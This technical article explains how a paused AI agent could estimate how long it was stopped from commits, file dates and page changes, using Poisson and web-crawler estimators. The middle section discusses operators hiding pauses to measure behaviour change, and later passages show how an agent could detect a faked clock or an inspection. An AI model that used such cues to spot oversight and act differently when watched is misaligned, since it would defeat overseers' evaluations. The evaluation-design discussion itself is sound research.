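# Estimating the length of a gap from drift in web pages, repositories and shared files

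## The paused agent and the changing world around it

An AI agent that stops and later resumes can use changes in the web pages, repositories, files and inboxes around it to estimate how long it was paused. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that reads and writes files, runs commands and answers messages, is working on a company's software. Its operator (whoever runs the agent and can stop, inspect and resume it) pauses it for an inspection at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and resumes it at 10 a.m. on Thursday. When the agent next opens the repository, the shared store that keeps every change to the code as a "commit", it finds ten commits added since it last read the history. Someone has also edited the design document, and there are thirty unread messages in the inbox. Even without a clock, the agent could infer from these changes that it has probably missed about two days.

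The statistics behind such an estimate come mostly from research on web crawling, which involves estimating how often pages change, and from methods that date things by how much they have changed. How these statistics apply to a paused agent is largely inferred.

A *pause* is the real time during which the agent is not running, here 43 hours. *Drift* is change in the agent's surroundings that the agent did not cause, and a *drift source* is anything readable that drifts, such as a page, a repository, a shared folder, a log or an inbox. The *gap*, written T, is the real time between the agent's last look at a source before the pause and its first look afterwards. The gap is usually a little longer than the pause and differs between sources, because the agent does not look at everything at the moment it stops.

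### How agent software pauses and resumes

A language model keeps no memory between calls. DataRobot's *Session persistence*, the documentation of an assistant for designing agents, explains that the software around the model stores the conversation and resends the history with each request. Pausing an agent can therefore be as simple as sending no further requests. OpenHands' *Pause and Resume*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, shows how an operator can call one function to pause the agent mid-task, add a message while it is stopped, and call another function to continue. One example in the guide waits five seconds before resuming. If it waited five weeks, the model would receive the same conversation unless the software added a date.

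The files are a separate matter. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* makes the point for its own agent toolkit: a saved session holds the prompts, the agent's tool calls and their results, but not the filesystem. So a resumed agent may have Tuesday's version of a file in its conversation and Thursday's version on disk. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that a session can outlive the machine it ran on, and that a replacement machine will lack the old files unless the operator preserved them through storage or snapshots. In Coder's *Task lifecycle* the workspace stops and its storage survives, and an agent that supports resumption continues with its earlier conversation after a rebuild that can take several minutes. (Coder has been dropping this feature from new releases since September 2026, in favour of a successor.)

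Some services can also preserve the contents of memory. E2B, which provides isolated machines for agents, saves both disk and memory by default when it pauses a machine, so running processes resume where they left off. With its disk-only option, the machine reboots on resumption. Daytona, a similar service, keeps memory through a pause but clears it at every stop. Clearing memory ends the running processes, and an agent that finds them gone has reason to think that something stopped, but it can't tell from this how long the gap lasted.

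A few products tell the agent which files have changed. When a user resumes a session, DataRobot's software adds a notice to the agent's instructions with the session's start, the time of last activity, a summary of earlier work and a list of tracked files that changed. To find these files, the software computes a hash of each tracked file when the session ends, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and compares it with a new hash on resumption. This detects modified and deleted files but misses new ones, which have no earlier hash. The code editor Zed has a similar tool that lists the files the user has modified since the agent last accessed them.

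### Reasons to hide a pause and reasons to reveal it

An operator who inspects an agent often wants to know whether it behaves differently afterwards, for example because the inspection led to a correction. The obvious method is to give it similar work before and after and compare the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, developed such a comparison for models before and after further training. "Drift" there means a change in the model's own tendencies, not in its surroundings. A second AI model judges the answers to the same questions both times. The judge need not be perfect, because its biases cancel if they are the same both times, though it will miss changes it cannot detect at all. To measure how much apparent change is only noise, Kaplan also compares two samples from one unchanged model, which should show no difference.

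Kaplan does not discuss pauses, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the agent knows on Thursday that someone inspected it on Wednesday. The before and after conditions now differ in one more respect, and this difference does not cancel out, because the agent could not have known of the inspection beforehand. If it now asks permission more often, the operator cannot tell whether the correction worked or the agent is being careful because it expects to be watched. Kaplan's method can detect shifts of a few percentage points, so even a small effect of the inspection could be mistaken for an effect of the correction. Kaplan acknowledges the general problem that a model that acts differently when a question looks like a test can invalidate any measurement of its behaviour. In the experiments, the more test-like questions showed at least as much change as the others, which is reassuring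 but does not rule out the problem.

How much this matters depends on how much such knowledge changes an agent's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several results. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added explicit statements of such awareness to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the answers.

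Those findings concern tests, and an agent can notice a pause without learning that it was tested. Coder's software, for example, automatically pauses an agent when its workspace has been idle for long enough, so an agent that works out it lost two days can't conclude from that alone that anyone examined it. Hiding a pause seems a sensible precaution in a careful comparison, but it is hard to justify a stronger claim.

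The reasons for revealing a pause are more mundane and probably apply more often, because the agent's information goes stale. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that by default treat the world as unchanged between messages. Such an agent may rely on an old result when it should check again, or waste effort looking up something that never changes. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a medical check-up for May 6 and returns to the conversation on June 5 to ask how to plan the evening. An assistant that overlooks the month in between may advise fasting for an appointment that has already passed. Its note of the booking is still accurate, but it has no record of whether the user went.

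For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a patch written against Tuesday's code, or a reply to a question that a colleague settled on Wednesday. Hiding a pause conflicts with keeping the agent's information current. An operator who hides a two-day pause leaves the agent with two-day-old information, and the agent will see the drift if it rereads everything to catch up. The operator can avoid this only by controlling what the agent reads, for instance by keeping some sources as they were when the pause began.

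### Whether, how long, and what date

Whether a pause happened, how long it lasted and what the date is now are separate questions, and a clue that settles one may leave the others open. For example, DataRobot's sample notice identifies the session as resumed and gives its last activity as 14:22 UTC on 31 March 2026, but does not include the current time. An agent with only that notice knows that it was stopped and when, but cannot calculate for how long.

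*Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026), a third-party account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes an optional feature that inserts the current UTC time into the conversation at set intervals and also lets the model request it. The feature was still in alpha testing in late August 2026. If a timestamp from before the pause is still in the conversation, the agent can subtract it from the current time to estimate the length of the gap. Without any record of when it was last active, the agent can't work out the length from the clock alone.

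The operator can also replace the system clock in this design with a program that supplies the time. The suggested use is a deployment system that supplies its scheduled start time instead of the machine's time. An operator could therefore supply Tuesday's time on a Thursday, though *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* does not draw this conclusion. An agent that suspected this would have to rely on drift instead.

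Drift comes in three forms, which differ in what the agent must already know to use them:

- Dates written on changes. If the newest commit bears the time 09:12 on Thursday, and the agent last read the history at 14:10 on Tuesday, the gap is at least 43 hours and 2 minutes. The agent needs no idea of how often people commit, only confidence that the date is right. The result is a minimum, because time may have gone by since the newest change.
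- Numbers of changes. With the dates removed, the commits still indicate a length, provided the agent knows how many usually arrive in a day. They do not by themselves indicate the date. About two days have passed, but two days from when is something the agent has to know already.
- The bare fact that something changed. DataRobot's comparison of hashes gives this and no more: one edit and forty edits to a file both appear as "modified". For a document that people revise every day, the result would almost always be the same after a week as after a year.

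An absence of changes can also mislead. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* points out that a model cannot distinguish a repository nobody has touched for six months from a conversation taking place six months ago. The newest date is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the model must know how active the repository normally is.

### Subtracting the agent's own time and its own changes

The gap includes time when the agent was working. In the example, the agent read the repository's history at 14:10 on Tuesday, worked until 15:00, resumed at 10:00 on Thursday and read the history again at 10:20. The gap is 44 hours and 10 minutes, including 70 minutes of work. Those 70 minutes matter little when the pause is 43 hours. But if the pause had lasted one hour, they would have made up more than half the gap, and an agent that treated the whole gap as paused time would have estimated the pause at more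 than twice its true length.

To make the correction, the agent has to know how long it worked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *AgentTime* that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer time from context. Their agents estimated their own working time fairly well when the transcript contained timestamps and similar cues, but were typically off by a factor of two to five without them. For long pauses, even a poor estimate of the working time is good enough.

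The agent must also leave out its own changes. Suppose two of the ten commits are its own, pushed between 14:10 and 15:00 on Tuesday. Only the other eight are drift, so an agent that counted all ten would overestimate the gap by a quarter. DataRobot's software avoids this by taking its fingerprints when the session ends, so they already include the agent's last edits. In a repository, the author's name usually shows which commits are the agent's own, but it may not when several copies of an agent share an account. For example, Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer "fork" a session into a second one with the same history. The fork's edits are real changes to the same files, and the original can see them.

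The inspection can also leave traces. If the operator corrects a configuration file on Wednesday, the change counts as drift because the agent did not make it. But the operator made the edit because of the pause, and would have made it whether the pause lasted two hours or two weeks. The agent should therefore not count it among the ordinary changes it uses to estimate elapsed time.

### Change rates and the Poisson process

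The *change rate* of a source, written λ (lambda), is the average number of times it changes per unit of time. This rate varies widely between sources. Cheng and colleagues sorted the 76 scenarios in their dataset by how fast their information goes out of date. They placed 29 in a slow group, which includes regulations and archival records, and 25 in a middle group, which includes reservations and forecasts. The other 22, including stock markets and competitive bidding, can change within seconds or minutes. These are broad categories, not measured rates, but they show why no single source suits every pause, since a regulation will probably be the same after a weekend while a share price will have moved within a minute.

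The agent can usually estimate how often a source changes from that source's own history. For example, if other people made 120 commits to a repository over the last thirty days, they averaged four a day. If the agent then finds eight new commits, it can estimate a gap of two days, when the true gap is about 1.8.

The reliability of the estimate depends on how regularly changes arrive. The usual starting point is the *Poisson process*, a model in which changes arrive independently of one another at a given average rate. A commit at noon, for example, makes another at half past twelve neither more nor less likely. Under this model, a source that averages four changes a day produces between five and eleven changes in two days about four times in five. If an agent finds eight changes, two days is the best estimate of the gap, but a three-day gap would produce eight or fewer about 15% of the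 time, and a one-day gap would produce eight or more about 5% of the time.

Commits to real repositories do not arrive independently, because people sleep, take weekends off and save up work to push all at once. Five commits that one developer pushes together are closer to one event than to five, and an agent that treats them as five independent arrivals will be too confident in its estimate of the gap's length.

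## From a number of changes to a length of time

In the coding agent example, eight new commits at four a day suggested a gap of two days. Dividing the number of changes by the change rate gives the *count estimate* of the gap. It works for any source whose changes the agent can count, and its error is easy to calculate if the changes follow a Poisson process.

### Dividing a count by a rate

Over a gap of T days, a source with a change rate of λ per day undergoes λT changes on average. An agent that finds N changes therefore estimates the gap as N/λ. In a Poisson process the variance of a count equals its mean, so N has a variance of λT and a standard deviation of √(λT). Dividing that by λ gives the standard error of the estimated gap, √(T/λ). The *relative error* is the standard error divided by the true length of the gap:

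relative error = 1/√(λT)

Suppose a repository receives ten commits a day and the gap lasts four days. The agent can expect 40 commits, give or take about six. The relative error is 1/√40, or 16%, which is about 15 hours. This percentage depends only on the expected number of changes, so the agent could estimate a four-hour gap to within the same 16% from a source that changes ten times an hour.

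| True gap, at ten changes a day | Expected changes | Relative error | Error in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.5 | 63% | 4 |
| 1 day | 10 | 32% | 8 |
| 4 days | 40 | 16% | 15 |
| 16 days | 160 | 8% | 30 |

A gap four times as long has half the relative error but twice the error in hours.

The agent has to infer the gap from the count. If it finds 40 commits, it can put the gap between 2.9 and 5.4 days with 95% confidence. If it finds none, the count gives an estimate of zero, which is certainly too short. A more useful figure is the length of gap that would have only a 5% chance of passing without a commit. That length is about 3/λ, or seven hours here, so a much longer gap is unlikely.

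A more sophisticated calculation from the same count would not give a better estimate. In *Optimal time estimation and the clock uncertainty relation for stochastic processes*, Prech, Landi and colleagues (2024) analyse an observer who sees a sequence of events without their times but knows how long each wait lasts on average. Over long periods, no estimate is better than the sum of the average waits, and the order of the events makes no difference. They also prove that no unbiased estimate can have a smaller variance. For a single Poisson source, every wait averages 1/λ, so the estimate after N changes is N/λ. An agent that wants an error below 16% therefore needs a busier source, more sources, or the dates of the changes.

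*Ultimate Kinetic Uncertainty Relation and Optimal Performance of Stochastic Clocks* (2024) notes that the Poisson process also describes the radioactive decay behind radiocarbon dating. The comparison is encouraging for the method, but the sources are less reliable than carbon-14, which decays at a constant rate. A repository's rate of change depends on how many people are working on it at the time.

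### When the agent sees only whether something changed

A single yes/no check, such as DataRobot's comparison of hashes, is very weak evidence of the length of a gap, but a hundred of them together can give quite a good estimate.

Under the Poisson model, a source with change rate λ stays unchanged through a gap of length T with probability e^(−λT). Suppose the agent checks n independent sources that all have this rate and finds that X of them have changed. The unchanged share, 1 − X/n, should be close to e^(−λT). Taking logarithms and solving for T gives the estimate:

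estimated gap = −ln(1 − X/n)/λ

For example, if 100 pages each change once every four days on average and 63 of them have changed, the unchanged share is 0.37. −ln(0.37) is 0.99, and dividing that by 0.25 changes a day gives a gap of just under four days.

The error follows from the variation in the unchanged share. If each source has probability q of staying unchanged, the observed share has variance q(1 − q)/n. A small error in q produces an error 1/q times as large in ln q, so the variance of the logarithm is about (1 − q)/(nq), which equals (e^(λT) − 1)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by λT gives

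relative error = √((e^(λT) − 1)/n)/(λT)

For a fixed number of sources, this error is smallest where λT = 2(1 − e^(−λT)), or about 1.59 changes per source. At that point, the relative error is 1.24/√n and about 80% of the sources have changed. The table compares yes/no checks on 100 sources with full counts from the same sources.

| Expected changes per source (λT) | Share changed | Error from yes/no checks | Error from full counts |
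|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 | 63% | 13% | 10% |
| 1.59 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 98% | 18% | 5% |

Counting each source's changes adds little when changes are rare, because a source that has changed has almost always changed just once. When changes are common, nearly every source has changed, and an estimate based only on whether each source changed depends on the few that haven't. At λT = 4, the agent expects about two unchanged sources in a hundred, and finding one instead of three raises the estimated gap by almost a third. There is also a 16% chance that all hundred have changed, in which case the formula gives an infinite gap, so the 18% in the table understates the error.

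Laboratories use the same formula to measure DNA. In digital PCR, a technician divides a sample among thousands of tiny compartments and tests each for the target sequence. The share of positive compartments gives the average number of molecules per compartment. In their review *dPCR*, Quan, Sauzade and Brouzes (2018) report that precision is best at an average of about 1.6 molecules per compartment, when 20% of compartments are empty, and that it improves with the square root of the number of compartments.

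*Digital PCR Modeling for Maximal Sensitivity, Dynamic Range and Measurement Precision* adds that knowing the best value has little practical use when measuring an unknown sample. A paused agent has the same difficulty, since it would have to know the gap to pick the ideal sources. But the choice need not be exact, because with 100 sources the relative error stays below 15% anywhere between 0.7 and 3 expected changes per source. Pages that change every four days would work for gaps of roughly three to twelve days. When the agent returns, it can tell that the gap is in this range if between 50% and 95% of the pages have changed.

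The formula assumes that all sources change at the same rate and that they change independently, and both assumptions are worth checking before an agent uses it. If the rates differ, treating them as equal makes the estimate too short, because the slowest sources stay unchanged for longer than the average rate would suggest. If one person corrects the same footer on thirty pages, the changes aren't independent, so the agent finds thirty changed pages but has observed only one event.

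### The crawler's version of the problem

Most of the work on yes/no checks comes from the design of web crawlers, the programs that download pages for search engines. A crawler has a clock, so it can measure exactly how long it has been since its last visit. It has to estimate how often the page changes in order to decide when to return. The agent has the reverse problem, with a known rate of change and an unknown interval.

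Cho (2001), in *Crawling the Web*, a Stanford dissertation, considered a crawler that visits one page n times at equal intervals. The obvious estimate of the rate of change is the number of visits that found a change, divided by the total time. But this counts at most one change between visits, even if the page changed several times. If the page changes twice per interval on average, the estimate is 57% too low, and more visits at the same interval don't correct it. Cho instead used the logarithm of the share of visits that found no change, as in the formula above. In his example, a crawler visits daily for ten days and finds a change six times. The obvious estimate is 0.6 changes a day, while the logarithm gives 0.92.

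The logarithm fails if every visit finds a change, because the unchanged share is then zero and the estimated rate is infinite. Cho's remedy was to add one half to both the number of unchanged visits and the total:

expected changes per interval = −ln((unchanged visits + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

He chose one half by looking for the constant that brings the average estimate closest to the true value when changes are infrequent. The ideal constant varies slightly with n but stays near one half even with only a few visits. In the ten-day example, the corrected estimate is about 0.85 changes a day. Cho later published the estimator with his supervisor Hector Garcia-Molina, and researchers who study crawling usually call it by both men's names.

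An agent can use the same correction because the rate and the interval appear in the equation only as a product. The crawler divides the result by the interval to get the rate, and the agent would divide it by the rate to get the gap. The agent would visit n pages with the same rate once each, whereas the crawler visits one page n times. Cho did not discuss this use, but his results on accuracy still apply if the pages change independently. At 1.5 changes per interval, he found a relative error of about 0.4 with 10 visits and 0.2 with 40, which agrees with 1.24/√n. The bias stays below 10% up to about 3.5 changes per interval with 20 visits, and up to about 5 with 80.

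The correction avoids an infinite answer, but it cannot add information that the checks did not provide. Suppose all 100 pages that change every four days have changed. The corrected estimate is 5.3 changes per page, or 21 days, but a gap of three months would almost certainly have given the same result. The agent can reasonably conclude that the gap was probably longer than two weeks, since all 100 pages would change in a 14-day gap only about 5% of the time.

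### The cost of learning the rate

So far the agent has known the change rate exactly. In practice it has to estimate the rate from a *baseline period*, the time before the pause in which it could observe the source. If it saw M changes in a baseline of length B, its estimated rate is M/B, and the count estimate becomes N × B/M. Both N and M vary by chance. Under the Poisson model their relative variances are about 1/N and 1/M, and for a ratio of independent counts these add:

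relative variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1/N + 1/M

The relative error is the square root of this sum. With 40 changes in the gap and 300 in a month-long baseline, the baseline's uncertainty raises the error from 16% to 17%. If the agent had watched the repository for a single day and seen ten commits, the error would be 35%, or 34 hours on a four-day gap. A baseline as long as the gap multiplies the error by about 1.4, and one ten times as long multiplies it by about 1.05. However long the gap, the relative error can't fall below 1/√M, so an agent that saw 25 changes before the pause will be uncertain by at least 20%.

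Without a baseline, the agent cannot convert the count into hours. Nurgalieva, Silva and Renner (2024), in *Tomography of clock signals using the simplest possible reference*, study how to characterise a clock by comparing its ticks with those of a Poisson process. They point out that if the rate of the Poisson process is unknown, the comparison still works, but only in units of that process. The agent could therefore say that forty commits' worth of time had passed, or that one gap was twice as long as another, but not how many days either had lasted.

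A default rate for similar sources can help when the baseline is short. Grimes and Ford (2008), in *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates*, studied this problem at Google, where new pages constantly entered the index without any history. They simulated a crawler estimating the change rate of a page that changes once a day. During most of the first 10 to 15 visits, the crawler had recorded either a change every time or no change at all, so the standard estimator gave no usable answer. They solved this by starting each page's record with two invented observations, chosen to reproduce the spread of rates in a sample of 10,000 real pages. In a later version, described in *Keeping a Search Engine Index Fresh* (Grimes, Ford and Tassone), the invented observations were a change after one hour and no change after 57 hours. Taken alone, they imply a change roughly every 57 hours, and real observations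 soon outweigh them. An agent could likewise start its estimate for an unfamiliar repository from the average for repositories of its kind.

Checking more sources does not remove an error in a rate that they all share. In *Flexible methods for uncertainty estimation of digital PCR data*, Chen, De Spiegelaere and colleagues (2025) simulated a 3% error in the amount of liquid dispensed, which affects every compartment filled from that liquid. When compartments held more than half a molecule on average, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than half the time. With thousands of compartments, the chance variation was smaller than the effect of the 3% error. An agent that checked thousands of pages using a slightly outdated rate would be overconfident for the same reason.

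### Bursts and the dispersion factor

When changes come in bursts, the count varies more than the Poisson model predicts. The *dispersion factor*, φ (phi), measures this as the variance of the count divided by its mean. It is 1 for a Poisson process and greater than 1 for a bursty source. The variance of the count is then φλT instead of λT, so the relative error of the count estimate is √(φ/(λT)).

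Suppose developers push commits in groups of five, and the pushes follow a Poisson process. If a four-day gap contains eight pushes on average, the agent can expect 40 commits. The number of pushes has a variance of 8. Each push contains five commits, so the number of commits has a variance of 25 × 8 = 200. Dividing 200 by the mean of 40 gives φ = 5. The relative error is then √(5/40), or 35%, the same as for a count of eight independent events. If the 40 commits had arrived independently, the error would have been 16%.

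The error is larger when the groups are uneven. If half the pushes contain one commit and half contain nine, the average is still five, but φ rises to 8.2 and the relative error to 45%. The agent can bring the error back to 35% by counting pushes instead of commits. More generally, the agent should count events that occur independently, such as editing sessions rather than individual saves, if the source shows where one ends and the next begins.

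Some sources change more regularly than a Poisson process. Nurgalieva and colleagues score a clock by dividing the square of its average wait by the variance of its waits, which gives a Poisson process a score of 1. If a source's waits are independent of one another, φ over a long period is the inverse of this score. For example, a scheduled report that appears every 24 hours on average, with a standard deviation of six hours, has a score of 16 and a φ of about 0.06. Estimating a four-day gap from four of these reports would give an error of about 13%, compared with 50% for four Poisson changes.

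A source that alternates between busy and quiet periods falls between these cases. Suppose a source switches between two states, with random waits that average 20 minutes in one and an hour in the other. The average wait is 40 minutes, but someone who begins watching at a random moment will wait 50 minutes on average for the next change, because that moment is more likely to fall in a long wait. Prech and colleagues show that this longer figure, the *mean residual time*, sets the limit on precision. In this example the variance is a quarter larger than for a Poisson process with the same average rate, so φ is 1.25.

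The agent can estimate φ by dividing the baseline period into stretches about as long as the gap, counting the changes in each, and dividing the variance of those counts by their mean. Thirty days contain only seven full stretches of four days, so the result could easily be wrong by half. Shorter stretches provide more counts but can miss a burst that lasts all week. If the same φ applies before and during the gap, the relative variance when the rate is learned becomes φ(1/N + 1/M).

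Researchers disagree about how often web pages depart from the Poisson model. Grimes, Ford and Tassone report that most earlier studies found fewer than 5% of pages inconsistent with it. In *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages*, Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe (2021) examined five months of edits to one frequently edited Wikipedia page and found that the waits between edits had the distribution the model predicts. This support is limited because it comes from one page, and a plot of the lengths of the waits does not show whether the short ones were clustered.

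Li, Cline and Loguinov, in *Temporal Update Dynamics under Blind Sampling*, consider non-Poisson updates quite common. They cite an analysis of Wikipedia in which the Poisson assumption led to an error of about a factor of a hundred in the download capacity needed to keep a copy fresh. The error in an estimated gap could be much smaller, but assuming φ = 1 without checking still seems unwise for any source that people edit by hand.

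### Nights and weekends

Grimes, Ford and Tassone mention pages that change mostly during the local daytime as one exception to the constant-rate Poisson model. The agent can handle this if it knows when it last read the source and how the rate varies over the week. Starting from that last read, it adds up the changes it expects in each hour. It estimates that the gap ended when the total reaches the number of changes it found.

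Suppose a repository receives one commit an hour from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and none at other times. That makes 40 a week, or 5.7 a day on average. An agent last reads the history at 15:00 on Friday and finds five new commits when it resumes. Dividing five by the average rate gives a gap of 21 hours, ending around noon on Saturday. Adding up the hourly rates instead gives two expected commits by 17:00 on Friday, none over the weekend and three more by noon on Monday, so the estimated gap is 69 hours.

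The running total also gives the error. A count of five has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the error range runs from when the expected total reaches 2.8, at about 9:45 on Monday, to when it reaches 7.2, at about 14:15. This range is only a few hours on a gap of nearly three days because the weekend was certain to pass without commits. If the agent had found only two commits, any time in the 64 hours from 17:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday would have fit equally well, because the expected total stays at two throughout.

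The same adjustment works for yes/no checks, with the expected number of changes over the gap replacing λT. The weekly pattern is hard to learn, however. A week has 168 hours, so a month with 160 commits provides an average of less than one commit for each hour of the week. The agent would do better to group the hours into a few classes, such as working hours, weekday evenings and weekends. It also needs to know its colleagues' time zone and the day and hour of its last look. If it knows only the average rate, it has to accept the larger error.

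### Noticing that a pause happened

An agent may also want to know whether it was paused at all, which requires a different calculation. A source that changes at an average rate λ has probability e^(−λT) of not changing during a pause of length T. At one change an hour, the chance of at least one change reaches 5% after about three minutes, 50% after 42 minutes and 95% after three hours. If the agent can read enough independent sources to total 60 changes an hour, the chance reaches 5% after about three seconds.

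These figures give the chance that a source changes during a pause, but a change may not be evidence of a pause. Sources also change while the agent is working, so one new commit doesn't indicate a pause if the agent last looked an hour ago. Changes are evidence of a pause only when there are more of them than the agent would expect in the time it believes has passed.

Suppose the agent believes that one hour has passed since it last read a source that changes once an hour on average. It expects one change and finds seven. If only an hour had passed, the probability of seven or more changes under a Poisson process would be about 0.00008. The agent would have good reason to reject its belief, and the count estimate of the gap would be seven hours.

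Most pauses are harder to detect than this. An agent that treated four or more changes as suspicious would raise a false alarm in about 2% of ordinary hours, and a pause would have to last about two hours and forty minutes for the agent to have an even chance of noticing it. A three-minute pause, by comparison, has a 5% chance of leaving any change at all. Short pauses are easier to notice if the agent happened to read the source just before and just after. If it believes two readings were ten seconds apart, it expects only 0.003 changes between them, so even one would be surprising.

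The test also depends on how well the agent knows its own working time. Without timestamps, its estimate can be off by a factor of two to five. If the agent worked for five hours but thought it was one, it should have expected five changes, and it would see seven or more about 24% of the time even without a pause.

Bursts weaken the evidence in the same way. Suppose the source still averages one commit an hour, but developers always push seven at a time. The chance of at least seven commits in an ordinary hour is then 13%, because one push is enough. An agent that assumed independent commits would put that chance at 0.008% and conclude, almost certainly too soon, that someone had paused it.

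## Modification times and rotated logs

The estimates so far used only the number of changes. If the changes are dated, an agent can estimate the gap much better from the latest date alone. Files usually have modification dates, and program logs often provide a rough record of time even without dates.

### The newest-date bound

The *newest-date bound* is the time from the agent's last look to the latest change it finds, and the gap is at least this long. In the coding agent's case, the bound was 43 hours and 2 minutes, 68 minutes less than the true gap.

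Under the Poisson model, the minimum falls short by about 1/λ on average. Changes arrive independently, so at any moment the time since the last change has the same distribution as the time until the next one, with a mean and standard deviation of 1/λ. An agent that adds 1/λ to the minimum therefore gets an estimate that is right on average, with a standard error of 1/λ.

At ten changes a day, that error is 2.4 hours, however long the gap lasted. Counting the same changes gives an error of 15 hours over four days and 30 hours over sixteen. Using the newest date instead of the count reduces the relative error from 1/√(λT) to 1/(λT), or from 16% to 2.5% when the agent expects forty changes. Counting would match that only if the source changed 1,600 times in the four days. Once the agent has the newest date, the number of changes is useful only for checking the rate.

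A wrong rate also causes a smaller error with timestamps than with counts. Suppose the agent assumes ten commits a day, but half the team was on holiday and the true rate was five. After four days it finds about twenty commits, so it estimates two days from the count, which is 48 hours too short. The newest commit is 4.8 hours old on average when the agent returns. The minimum from that commit's timestamp doesn't depend on the rate, and the agent adds 2.4 hours to it, so this estimate is 2.4 hours too short on average.

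An agent that doesn't know when it last looked can estimate the gap by subtracting the newest date it saw before the pause from the newest date it sees now. If changes occur at rate λ, each date is on average 1/λ earlier than the time the agent looked, so these average delays cancel in the subtraction. The standard error rises to √2/λ, or 3.4 hours at ten changes a day.

Bursts and quiet periods still affect the error. If the ten daily commits arrive in two pushes of five, the relevant rate is two a day and the error is 12 hours. The error can be larger on weekends. If an agent returns at noon on Sunday to the repository that receives one commit an hour during working hours on weekdays, the newest commit may date from 16:30 on Friday, which would make the minimum 43.5 hours too short.

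### Learning a rate from last-modified dates

The agent needs to know the rate λ to add 1/λ, but many sources show only when they last changed. *Estimation of Internet File-Access/Modification Rates from Indirect Data* (Matloff, 2005) considers an observer who visits a file at regular intervals and sees only the date of its last change. The observer can estimate the rate from how late in each interval the last change falls. A file that changes very often will have changed just before the visit. If a file changes rarely, an interval seldom contains more than one change, and a single change is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval.

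For intervals of length τ (tau), the average position of the last change, among intervals that contain one, is

average position = τ/(1 − e^(−λτ)) − 1/λ

The observer finds the λ that makes this equal the average in the data. With daily visits, a page that changes ten times a day last changes, on average, 90% of the way through the day, or 2.4 hours before the visit. The figure is 72% for three changes a day and 58% for one, and it approaches 50% for slower pages.

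The average position hardly moves at low rates, so dates alone are a poor guide to how often a slow page changes. In Matloff's simulations of 50 visits, yes/no checks were more accurate than dates unless the file changed more than about 3.7 times per interval. With 200 visits, the threshold was about 3.

Matloff compared the two methods as alternatives, but an agent can also combine them. For each visit, it measures the time back to the latest change, or back to the previous visit if nothing changed. It then estimates the rate of change by dividing the number of visits that found a change by the sum of these times. Under the Poisson model, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of visits that found a change. For thirty daily visits to a page that changes five times a day, the error is 18%, compared with 44% from yes/no checks and 8% from a full count.

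A daily routine can make the method based on dates fail. Suppose a page averages one change a day, always around noon, and the observer visits at midnight. The last change always falls halfway through the interval, so the estimated rate is close to zero. Matloff's remedy is to treat many days as one long interval. He tested both methods on records of visits to three of his own web pages, each with 4,469 to 22,853 visits. People visited less at night, and the timing did not fit the Poisson model well, but the larger of the two estimates had a bias of only around 10%. Edits may follow a different pattern from readers' visits.

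### What a modification time records

A file's *modification time* is the time of the last write to it. According to Debian's *inode(7)*, a Linux manual page, changing a file's owner or permissions does not affect its modification time. Each write replaces the previous date, but the newest-date bound uses only the latest one. A shared folder of 200 files that each change once every twenty days has ten changes a day, and the latest date among them gives an error of 2.4 hours. The folder also has its own modification time, which changes when someone creates or deletes a file in it, so even a deletion leaves a date.

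An agent that can write files can also check the time by creating an empty file and reading its modification time, which the system normally sets to the current time. On a network drive, that time may come from the file server's clock. GNU's *File timestamps*, part of the manual for the standard command-line tools on Linux, warns that this clock may disagree with the machine's own, so that files appear to come from the future or the past. An operator who sets a false time on the agent's machine could therefore overlook the server's clock. The dates on existing files matter most to an agent that can only read files or does not trust the clock.

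The newest-date bound depends on a single date, so one wrong date can ruin it. If 199 files in a folder have correct dates and one is dated next March, the agent will conclude that the current date is next March or later. A date that is too early does less harm, because the next-newest file usually gives a minimum gap that is only slightly shorter. Before relying on a surprising date, the agent should check whether other files have dates close to it.

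Time zones can produce smaller errors in either direction. Windows usually stores dates in universal time, but the older FAT format stores the local time of the computer that saved the file. In an example from Microsoft's *File Times*, someone saves a file at 3 p.m. in Washington State, and a computer in New York displays the time as 3 p.m. New York time, three hours too early. According to Microsoft's *Why does the timestamp of a file increase*, dates on a FAT drive, such as a USB stick, also move by an hour when the clocks change in spring and autumn.

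Windows also does not fully update a file's last write time until every program writing to it has closed it. A log that a program keeps open for days may therefore look older than its latest line.

### Copying, unpacking, syncing and checking out

Many everyday operations leave a file with a date that doesn't match the age of its contents. On Linux, an ordinary copy is dated to when it was made, though GNU's manual for the copying command, *cp*, lists options that keep the original date. Copies on Windows generally keep it by default. *Why do timestamps change when I copy files to a floppy?* (Chen, 2004) explains a difference of at most two seconds between a copy's date and the original's, which occurs because floppy disks store dates less precisely.

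Unpacking an archive usually restores the files' old modification times. By default, the archiving program tar gives each file the time stored in the archive, according to its GNU manual (2023). If a colleague unpacks fifty of last year's reports on Wednesday, the new files appear with last year's dates, and an agent that looked only for recent dates would miss them.

Linux files have a separate *status change time*, which updates whenever someone writes to the file, renames it or alters its permissions. The usual command for changing file dates, *touch*, cannot set this one to a chosen value, according to its GNU documentation. If a file's modification time is in March but its status change time is on Wednesday, something happened to it on Wednesday. Some systems repeat the modification time in place of the status change time, so this clue is not always available.

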